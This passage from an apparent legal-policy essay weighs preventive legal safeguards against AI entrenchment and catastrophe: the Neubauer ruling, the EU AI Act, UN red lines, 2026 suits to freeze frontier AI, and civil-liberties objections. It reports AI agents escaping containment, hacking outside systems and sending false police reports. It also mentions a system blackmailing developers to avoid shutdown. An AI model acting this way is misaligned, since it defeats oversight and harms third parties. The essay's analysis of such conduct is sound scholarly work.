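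Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for future generations, and the court interpreted this as a duty to reach climate neutrality. Parliament had adopted the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a budget for emissions. The German Advisory Council on the Environment had estimated that, from 2020, Germany could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide if the aim was a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C.

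The Act would have let the country use about 6 gigatonnes of this budget by 2030, leaving less than one gigatonne, which is little more than a year's emissions at the 2019 rate. Almost everything people do still involves emissions, including heating a home, driving to work and running a business. To stay within the budget, a later government would have had to restrict many of these freedoms drastically and at short notice.

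The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom. The law already permitted the emissions that would make future restrictions necessary, and those emissions were irreversible, so a person who waited for the restrictions before suing would be too late. Parliament therefore had to spread the burden fairly over time, and could not let one generation use most of the budget while leaving nearly all of the sacrifice to the next.

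The complainants won only in part. The court did not find that Germany had failed in its duty to protect their lives and health, because Parliament has wide discretion in how to meet that duty and its efforts were not plainly inadequate. The court also left the 2030 target in place and gave Parliament until the end of 2022 to set rules for the period after 2030. Within months, Parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

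The court admitted that the budget was uncertain. But it held that lawmakers must take even the possibility of serious or irreversible damage into account when there are sufficiently reliable signs of it. This threshold is much lower than the one in *Winter*, although it applies to a legislature's duty to plan and does not let a claimant stop a particular project.

### Whether the reasoning reaches political entrenchment

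Suppose a parliament let its army replace soldiers with AI over ten years. Each year, fewer people could refuse an illegal order, and recruiting and training soldiers again would be slow and expensive. A citizen might argue, as Neubauer did, that each step was lawful but that together they used up something later generations would need.

The main difficulty is that nobody has worked out how many soldiers able to refuse orders a democracy needs. The answer would depend on how they were organised, who controlled the machines and what rival forces existed. The German court has insisted on a measure it can check. In January 2022 it refused to hear complaints against the climate laws of individual German states because no state had its own emissions budget that judges could check even roughly.

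A case can succeed even when a measurement is missing. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women persuaded the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. Part of the violation was that Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or otherwise quantified its emissions limits. Scientists knew how to calculate a carbon budget, so Switzerland could do what the court asked.

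The future harm also differs in kind, because in *Neubauer* a later government would impose the restrictions while obeying the constitution, whereas in the robot army case a ruler would impose them by breaking it, and might never do so. A judge could connect the emissions directly to the restrictions, but buying robots would lead to losing the courts only if somebody decided to seize power.

Another group of German rulings may be a better model. Since the 1990s the Constitutional Court has let any voter challenge a European treaty by arguing that it would leave the German parliament with too little to decide, which would make the right to vote worthless. In 2011 the court applied this idea to loan guarantees for Greece and other euro countries. It upheld the guarantees, but said parliament may not permanently give up control of the budget through commitments whose size nobody can foresee.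 The judges asked whether parliament could still decide, which did not require a figure for how much power it had to keep.

A voter could use similar reasoning against a law that gave one office lasting control of the state's AI systems, since later parliaments might be unable to take that control back. No court has extended the reasoning this way, and it would work only in countries that let voters bring such claims. The German court has rejected most of the treaty challenges it has heard.

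The order in *Neubauer* may be easier to copy than the reasoning behind it. The judges told Parliament to plan beyond 2030 but did not set a new emissions target themselves. A court could similarly require a government that automates its police or army to set out in law who will be able to stop the machines at each stage, and how.

### A duty to prevent extinction

Some lawyers think that states are already obliged to act against the gravest risks from AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) bases this obligation on the precautionary principle and the right to life. It argues that AI might cause human extinction, and that most experts accept the chance is above zero, although nobody knows how probable it is. It treats precaution as a general principle of international law that requires states to act, rather than merely permitting them to, and bars them from using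 scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay when the damage could be serious or irreversible. It also argues that the right to life in human rights treaties gives states a positive duty to protect people, and that this duty includes precaution when a threat is large, grave and uncertain.

They compare AI researchers to small island states in the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when the evidence of climate change was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said his country could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

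Druzin and colleagues place extinction by AI in a category of risk where scientists disagree about whether the threat exists at all. That makes it unlike the risks in most of the cases they rely on. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found against Romania over a gold mine that used cyanide, after a dam had failed there and polluted rivers. Cyanide was known to be poisonous, but it was uncertain how it had affected the people nearby.

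The legal status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. Many environmental treaties contain it, but a World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making it part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst accepts it as general law only for the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that states have applied it to food, chemicals and medicines, and that its purpose from the start was to protect human beings. The principle can therefore extend to new subjects, but it is less clear whether it already covers AI, since past extensions usually happened when states agreed to them.

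Much then depends on whether the precautionary principle requires states to act or only permits them to. The best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that a lack of full certainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it does not say what a state must do, and "cost-effective" leaves the state a lot of room. The tribunal's 2011 opinion supports reading the principle as a duty, since it told states that sponsor deep seabed mining to take precautions wherever there were "plausible indications of potential risks". The international lawyer James Crawford described a weaker reading, on which precaution justifies regulation.

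Druzin and colleagues also want to require AI developers to prove their products safe before selling them, since developers hold most of the information. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice refused to interpret a river treaty as reversing the burden in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

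Critics also object to the drawbacks of precaution. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that the benefits of AI are certain but the existential danger is not, and would postpone regulation until officials know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that this knowledge may come too late. Deciding between these positions requires some estimate of the probabilities, and precautions carry their own risks.

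The right to life is a stronger basis for preventive claims. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2018 that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from companies, and may violate the right even if nobody dies. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the deaths of people killed when a methane explosion at a rubbish tip buried their homes. An expert report had warned of such an explosion two years before it happened. A claim against a government that ignored an equally specific warning about an AI system would be fairly strong. A general warning that AI might kill everyone is much harder to turn into a particular duty that a judge could enforce.

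So the argument is convincing as a defence of states that choose to regulate, but less convincing as a claim that states are breaking the law today. A 2001 World Trade Organization ruling on asbestos supports the defence, because the appeal judges held that a government may base health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. The argument also covers only part of the danger of lock-in, because a regime could disable every court while keeping its population alive. A claimant would then need to rely on other rights, such as the right to vote in genuine elections.

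*Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky, proposes making producers of autonomous AI legally responsible for preventing violations of basic rights. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that AI may cause harm too quickly for rules that respond to past cases, and that lawmakers cannot foresee every harm in enough detail to ban it. Developers could train a system on court decisions so that it predicts whether judges would condemn an action and refrains if they would. The proposal is only partly preventive, because its sanction is liability.

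### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, combines bans, checks before a system goes on the market and a right to complain. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. An amendment in July 2026 postponed some of those dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| Applies from | What applies |
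|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring, indiscriminate collection of face images and emotion recognition at work and in schools |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable models |
| 2 August 2026 | The right to complain to national authorities, and the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
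| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, welfare and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices |

The bans are structural safeguards, and companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live face recognition in public to search for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, but they normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first, as with a warrant.

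High-risk systems will have to pass an assessment before anyone can sell them. Many public bodies will also have to consider how a system could affect people's rights before using it. Such an assessment might have exposed the arithmetic behind Robodebt before the government sent out any demands, although Australian officials went ahead despite a legal warning. Because the rules were postponed, Europeans will not have this protection until the end of 2027.

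The complaint rights are weaker. Anyone can report a suspected breach to the national authority, but the Act does not entitle them to compensation. People affected by certain high-risk decisions will be able to ask for an explanation, which would help them find out that software was involved, the first step of a claim.

Druzin and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act because it does not directly address extinction, although it requires high-risk systems to have a way for people to stop them. The criticism is fair about the Act's bans, which cover what people do with AI rather than how capable it may become. It is less fair about the duties for the most capable models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Commission has endorsed a code of practice that lists loss of human control as one of these risks. It is uncertain how far these duties reach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits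 Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their agents hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

The EU AI Act's biggest gap in preventing entrenchment is that it does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government could therefore buy a robot army without any assessment under the Act.

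### The UN rights chief's call for red lines

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has treated existential risk from AI as a human rights matter. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that he shared the concern of people in the industry that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". Three years earlier, the Institute for Human Rights and Business had complained that talk of existential risk ignored human rights standards.

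The UN rights chief asked the countries that host or supply AI companies to agree on red lines that AI must never cross, and wanted independent bodies to verify that companies comply. He also said he would write to the companies directly (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*). His complaint that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" would fit either a rights campaign or a paper on lock-in.

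Türk's two examples of AI that is "too powerful" are a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Testers can observe both behaviours, which makes them easier to verify than a limit on intelligence. But by these examples, a system counts as too powerful only once it has misbehaved, so a model with a secret loyalty could avoid being counted.

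Türk's speech created no obligations. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out that the Human Rights Council cannot bind states. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but governments had not done so when Türk spoke.

### The suit to halt frontier AI

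On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking limits on AI development that governments had not imposed. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the injunction they want would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the filing. It would also bar them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones on their own.

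The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private groups seek an order against unlawful or unfair business practices. They object to five practices, according to Bot Mutiny:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
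- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers interference with the health, safety or property of the public.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies. The plaintiffs describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later. They say other AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a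 catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, the kind of compulsory insurance Gabriel Weil proposes could not work for the worst cases, or would amount to a ban.

California state court suits the plaintiffs because its judges do not have to apply the federal standing rules that defeated the claimants in *Lyons* and *Clapper*. The Unfair Competition Law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property, but the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not spend them just to sue. The nonprofits therefore say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). When deciding whether to grant a temporary order, California judges also weigh the strength of the case against the harm on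 each side, so a grave but uncertain danger can justify an order more easily than under *Winter*.

Winning will be much harder than getting a hearing. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers were cautious about whether anyone can sue to stop an AI disaster before it happens. No statute forbids a company to build AI that is smarter than people, so the plaintiffs have to argue that doing so is a nuisance or is unfair in some general sense. Hacking is plainly illegal when a person does it on purpose, but the law is unsettled when a company's software does it without instructions. The plaintiffs' best precedent may be a California case about lead paint. An appeal court held in 2017 that manufacturers had created a public nuisance by promoting the paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. The plaintiffs could use the AI companies' warnings as proof of similar knowledge.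 But lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas most of the harm in this case is still a prediction.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but doubts that it justifies this order. He argues that evidence of a technology's risks does not establish that the law lets a judge suspend it. He also thinks the plaintiffs too readily treat the companies' incomplete understanding of their models as a lack of control, since people manage many risky things, such as medicines, without being able to predict them fully.

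The order would be difficult to supervise because a judge would have to decide whether a model that is better at programming but worse at biology is "more capable". California courts can also decline unfair competition claims that would draw them into complicated economic policy, and the companies will probably argue that a ban on new models is a prior restraint on speech. The order would bind only five developers, so if DeepSeek or another rival carried on, a freeze might change who leads in AI without making anyone safer. However, a judge can lift or narrow an injunction as evidence comes in, so it is easier to reverse than a permanent new agency.

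A narrower order would be more likely to succeed. Judges are used to ordering companies to fix specific dangers, and the hacking incidents are recent and well documented. A court could require independent checks on how the companies contain their agents and leave the question of superhuman AI to legislators.

State governments have asked for orders closer to this. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September the state asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November, and OpenAI could end the voluntary pause at any time. In October another eight states sued OpenAI. They want to bar it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure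 the systems share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Public officials can usually sue on behalf of everyone in their state, so they have less trouble with standing than a nonprofit.

Companies that slow down may also be sued for it. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September antitrust case in which the plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back a product. The companies could stop at the same time much more safely under a court order than under a private agreement.

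Meta declined to comment on the November suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no judge had ruled. California gives defendants thirty days to respond after they receive the papers, so their answers may not come before mid-December.

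## What rights advocates fear in preventive safeguards

The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 want a judge to stop AI companies from building more capable models before anyone has shown that those models would hurt people. Many rights advocates distrust such powers even when they share the fear behind them. Governments have used preventive powers against innocent people and inconvenient publishers, and have often kept those powers after the danger passed.

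Rights groups support some preventive measures. The ACLU would rather have a ban on police face recognition than sue over its misuse. In June 2023, two Amnesty International employees urged AI companies to check their products for human rights risks "before it's too late". Rights groups worry about how a government or agency could use a preventive power, and against whom.

### Restraint on people who have done nothing

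Preventive measures restrict people because of a prediction, and nobody can prove that they would have stayed harmless. A criminal court punishes people for something they did, after a trial that presumes them innocent. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from serious harm, and that this sometimes justifies coercion before a crime. But they warn that governments can use preventive orders to avoid the safeguards of a criminal trial. They want the state to presume that people are harmless, choose the least restrictive measure that will work, and detain people as a danger to others only if they have already committed a serious offence.

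Governments went well beyond such limits after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States detained 762 foreigners on immigration charges during the investigation and generally held them until the FBI cleared them, which took 80 days on average, according to the Justice Department's inspector general. It has held about 780 men at Guantánamo Bay since 2002 and never charged most of them with a crime. In Britain, a 2001 law let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Britain's highest court ruled in December 2004 that this violated human rights, partly because the law left equally dangerous British suspects free. But British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so the government could keep holding the men. In March 2005 Parliament replaced detention with "control orders", which could impose curfews, electronic tags and limits on visitors,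 again without a conviction.

Preventive detention catches innocent people partly because would-be attackers are so rare. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it became easy, whatever the punishment. At one in a million, a country of 60 million would have 60 such people. A test that identified 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 59 plotters and about 600,000 innocent people, or roughly 10,000 for each plotter. Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even to reach that ratio, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

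Most proposals to prevent lock-in are aimed at officials and companies. Limiting how many military AI systems one person may direct imprisons nobody, and a president has no personal right to an army. Requiring a permit to train large models is harder to justify because it restricts developers who may have harmed nobody. But airlines and drug makers also need permission in advance, and a company that is refused a permit loses money without its directors being detained. This objection is therefore strongest against measures aimed at individuals, such as detaining researchers because they know how to build a dangerous model.

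### Permits for models as permits for speech

American courts strongly prefer redress to prevention in free speech cases. A *prior restraint* is a government ban or permit requirement that stops expression before it takes place. Courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional, even where they would let someone sue over the same words afterwards.

The leading case concerned Jay Near, whose Minneapolis newspaper accused local officials of working with gangsters and regularly attacked Jews. A judge shut it down under a Minnesota law that treated a "scandalous" newspaper as a public nuisance, the same kind of wrong the nonprofits now accuse AI companies of. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Officials could sue Near for libel, but the state could not silence him in advance. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping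 a newspaper from printing troop ships' sailing dates in wartime.

Software complicates this because it is both a text and a working tool. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Export rules classed such programs as munitions, so he needed a government licence. He sued with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeal court ruled two to one that his source code, the text that programmers write and read, was expression and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before any rehearing took place. The ruling is therefore not binding, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

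Mark and Scher (2025), who work for organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, argue in *Governing AI R&D* that this reasoning fits model weights poorly. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, since engineers write and discuss them. But the weights are up to trillions of numbers that nobody reads as text. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine uses, which the *Bernstein* ruling did not protect. A critic could answer that researchers do study weights, and that publishing them is one way to share a scientific result. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects weights.

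Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people write with a model's help. If a licence required the model to refuse certain questions, judges might treat that requirement as a rule about the content of speech, which the government would have to tailor narrowly to a compelling purpose. They still think a licensing scheme could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each denial of a licence. Courts have already upheld limits on software, including computer files for making untraceable guns, because of what the software does. Mark and Scher are probably right that Congress could require permits for the most dangerous models.

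But another part of their proposal is a good example of what critics fear. A major federal rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, then 30 to 60 days of public comment (sometimes 180), then a further review. Mark and Scher think AI changes too fast for this, and say Congress must "carve out exceptions" for model licensing and for the classification of AI research. A small developer or a civil liberties group would then have no right to object before a rule decided who may publish a model. They could still sue afterwards, but that is usually slow and expensive. Speed does matter, because a rule that takes a year to write may require tests that are already out of date. But an agency could hear objections in much less than 180 days, and the proposal would be easier to defend if it required that.

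### Watching data centres and watching everyone

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. Neither secrecy nor the threat of punishment would stop every would-be bomber, so he thinks survival would require governments to detect and stop people as they prepared an attack.

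Bostrom imagines an intensive surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck. Its cameras and microphones send everything to AI systems, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output. It would take years to build, while a new danger might emerge with only days of warning, so he considers building it in advance and keeping most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it would carry a risk even if nobody intended to switch it on.

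Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build any of this. In practice, he would start with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials in biology laboratories. He also suggests that using a surveillance system might require permission from several independent parties.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that even ordinary-sounding limits on AI development would lead to mass surveillance. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Markus Anderljung, Cullen O'Keefe and others that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. (Earlier sections discuss Anderljung and O'Keefe's later work on liability and law-following AI.) The chips that train AI models are also in computers that people use for games, and volunteers can pool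 their machines over the internet. People could therefore get around a rule unless it covered those machines, which would require monitoring people's homes. Howard quotes the AI policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who studied how to monitor chips and called surveillance of personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

How much surveillance a rule needs depends on what it is meant to prevent. A rule meant to keep a certain AI capability, such as help with making a virus, away from everyone would need more surveillance as training became cheaper. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of training an image classifier of a given quality fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If language models got cheaper at the same rate, a model that cost $100 million,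 Howard's 2023 figure for GPT-4, would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. Inspectors who began with a few companies would then have to watch thousands of organisations, and the rule would eventually fail unless they were given more and more power to enforce it.

If the aim is to stop one group from getting so far ahead that nobody can resist it, the gap that matters is between the best AI and everyone else's. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the largest data centres, however cheap older models became. These buildings are hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could count chips and measure power use without reading anyone's messages.

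This kind of monitoring has risks too. A government could lower the reporting threshold year by year, or demand to know what a cloud company's customers were doing. And if a discovery let people train the best models on ordinary computers, watching data centres would no longer be enough. But Howard's objection is much more convincing against a permanent ban on a capability than against inspecting the leading developers.

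### Emergency powers and secrecy that outlast their reason

After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency. Police could search homes and officials could put people under house arrest without a judge's prior approval. Within weeks, officials used the house arrest power on at least 24 climate activists ahead of a UN climate conference. Parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended in November 2017, after a new law made modified versions of its main powers permanent.

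A secret power can persist because outsiders cannot check whether it works. From 2006 a secret court allowed the US National Security Agency to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the public learned of this only in 2013, from Edward Snowden. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then reviewed the programme and found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

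Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher works it out alone. Mark and Scher offer this "born secret" rule as a precedent for classifying AI research. They know of only one case in which a court directly considered whether the rule violates free speech. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The article's author, Howard Morland, believed that letting a few experts put a subject off limits protected the nuclear establishment from criticism.

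The rule may have done some good. Mark and Scher point out that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state actor possessing a nuclear weapon. But uranium and plutonium are also hard to get, so it is unclear how much secrecy helped, and AI research has no such physical constraint. Classification could also increase the risk of entrenchment. If only a few officials and companies could read the best research, they would have something close to the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, and rivals would find it harder to notice this or catch up.

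Emergency rules can also last for years in less dramatic ways. US agencies may skip public comment when they have "good cause". Mark and Scher describe rules on revoking pilots' licences, which the government issued without public comment in 2003, more than a year after the attacks that prompted them. A court accepted that the government had good cause. Mark and Scher also cite a 2012 government audit that found agencies had issued about a third of major rules without first asking for comments.

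Some of these powers do end. Congress gave Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law behind the phone records programme, an expiry date and let it lapse in March 2020. Expiry dates therefore help, though a parliament may keep renewing a power, as France's did during its state of emergency.

There is also a case for acting in calm times so that nobody has to improvise in a crisis. Bostrom thinks a careful surveillance project could even reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a more reckless one. Mark and Scher similarly present permits as a way to prevent an emergency well in advance. This argument is reasonable for ordinary rules with normal court review but weaker for new secret powers, since a government that already has them may still ask for more in a crisis, and AI-enabled attacks could make crises frequent.

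### Licences, large companies and open models

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities", as Brookings recounts. Microsoft's president soon said something similar. Critics noticed that the companies asking for licences were the ones best placed to get them. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over billions of dollars of revenue, which a new competitor cannot do.

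Once developers publish a model's weights, anyone can retrain it for another purpose, so the developers can never guarantee how people will use it. Howard argues that any licence demanding such a guarantee would therefore rule out open models. He would regulate harmful uses instead, for example by requiring checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive equipment such as a machine that prints DNA. When he wrote in 2023, the best open models matched only the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones. By late 2026 they were some months behind the best models that companies had released, so the public would now lose more from a licence that excluded them.

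In their 2023 article, Kapoor and Narayanan add that having few suppliers is dangerous in itself. If thousands of products use one model, a hacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all. A job applicant misjudged by that model might be rejected by every employer that uses it. They also see the lobbying for licences as a form of *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

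Narayanan and Kapoor propose a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because people and organisations take time to adapt. They distrust efforts to predict and prevent AI catastrophes, and they see some value in liability but worry about proving what caused a harm. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. This includes protecting the free press and whistleblowers, setting up early warning systems, and requiring companies to report failures. They believe these measures would help whether AI turns out to be ordinary or superintelligent.

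They also support open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to adopt them cautiously and be ready to change course.

Some of the essay's evidence is out of date. It said that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The argument about slow adoption is stronger because it covers hospitals, armies and courts as well as technology firms. Narayanan and Kapoor still held the same general view in 2026, when they wrote about AI systems that had escaped human control.

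Critics complain both that licensing can't be enforced and that it would shut out competitors. Both can be true if licensing shuts out law-abiding small developers while criminals and hostile states ignore it. But the first complaint weakens the second, because a rule too weak to stop determined developers is unlikely to give anyone a lasting monopoly.

Supporters of licensing reply that it doesn't have to cover everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth group Encode Justice, backs a tiered system with requirements that depend on risk. That would spare many small firms, but it would not help anyone who wants to publish a very capable open model.

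Other researchers doubt that an agency could do the job well. Carpenter (2024) examined whether the approach used for new medicines would suit the most advanced AI and found several mismatches, including that the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain. Ho (2024) reviewed proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and cautioned against rushing into heavy regulation because computer scientists may suggest measures that are illegal and lawyers may suggest ones that are technically impossible.

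Resilience also has limits as a defense against entrenchment. A hospital can recover from a cyberattack because it still has staff, money and a working government around it. If a ruler had disabled the courts and the press, the institutions that were supposed to recover would be the ones under attack. Resilience is therefore most useful before anyone gains that much power, when open models, rival companies and a free press can make it harder to do so.

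### Claims of unlimited harm

In 1942 the US government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. The army said that some might help Japan and that it had no time to find out which. Fred Korematsu refused to leave and challenged his conviction, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1944, accepting a prediction of disaster that the judges could not check. A federal judge overturned the conviction almost forty years later, after researchers showed that government lawyers had withheld evidence contradicting the army's claims.

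Claims about AI and the far future could be even harder to resist, because the harm they describe has almost no upper limit. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a rights group that investigates automated systems. They criticise *longtermism*, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today. If ten trillion people could live in the future provided humanity avoids extinction, then lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten million lives on average. By this arithmetic, it would be worth imprisoning a million innocent people to get that reduction, which is the kind of trade that rights are meant to rule out.

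The probabilities are also very uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters cannot estimate catastrophic AI risk from past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, or work it out from known rules, as a poker player does with odds. Estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

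Judges vary in how much proof they demand, and a court may not examine a government's prediction closely when the government invokes national security. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices who ruled against the government wrote that publication would have to "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one. But in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned people from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that those groups were about to attack the United States. In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit likewise asked mainly whether the military's fear was reasonable.

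This is a serious objection to using enormous numbers to justify coercion, but it does not defeat every argument for acting early. The case for waiting before an irreversible decision holds even when the possible losses are ordinary and finite. And if very large harms count in favor of a safeguard that prevents them, they also count against one that makes them more likely. If permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction, a measure that made extinction less likely by one in a million but permanent tyranny more likely by the same amount would have no net benefit. Supporters of a safeguard therefore cannot justify it just by describing a terrible enough disaster.

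Narrower claims are also easier to test. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet seen AI cause destruction. A court can now examine records and witnesses from the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, though these incidents are weak evidence that AI will cause human extinction.

Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks. They also suggest that human rights violations erode democracy and that weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against the gravest threats, a link longtermists may overlook. If they are right, protecting people like Robert Williams also helps protect the future. They acknowledge that research is needed to show how much longtermists neglect such dangers.

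### Attention to people harmed now

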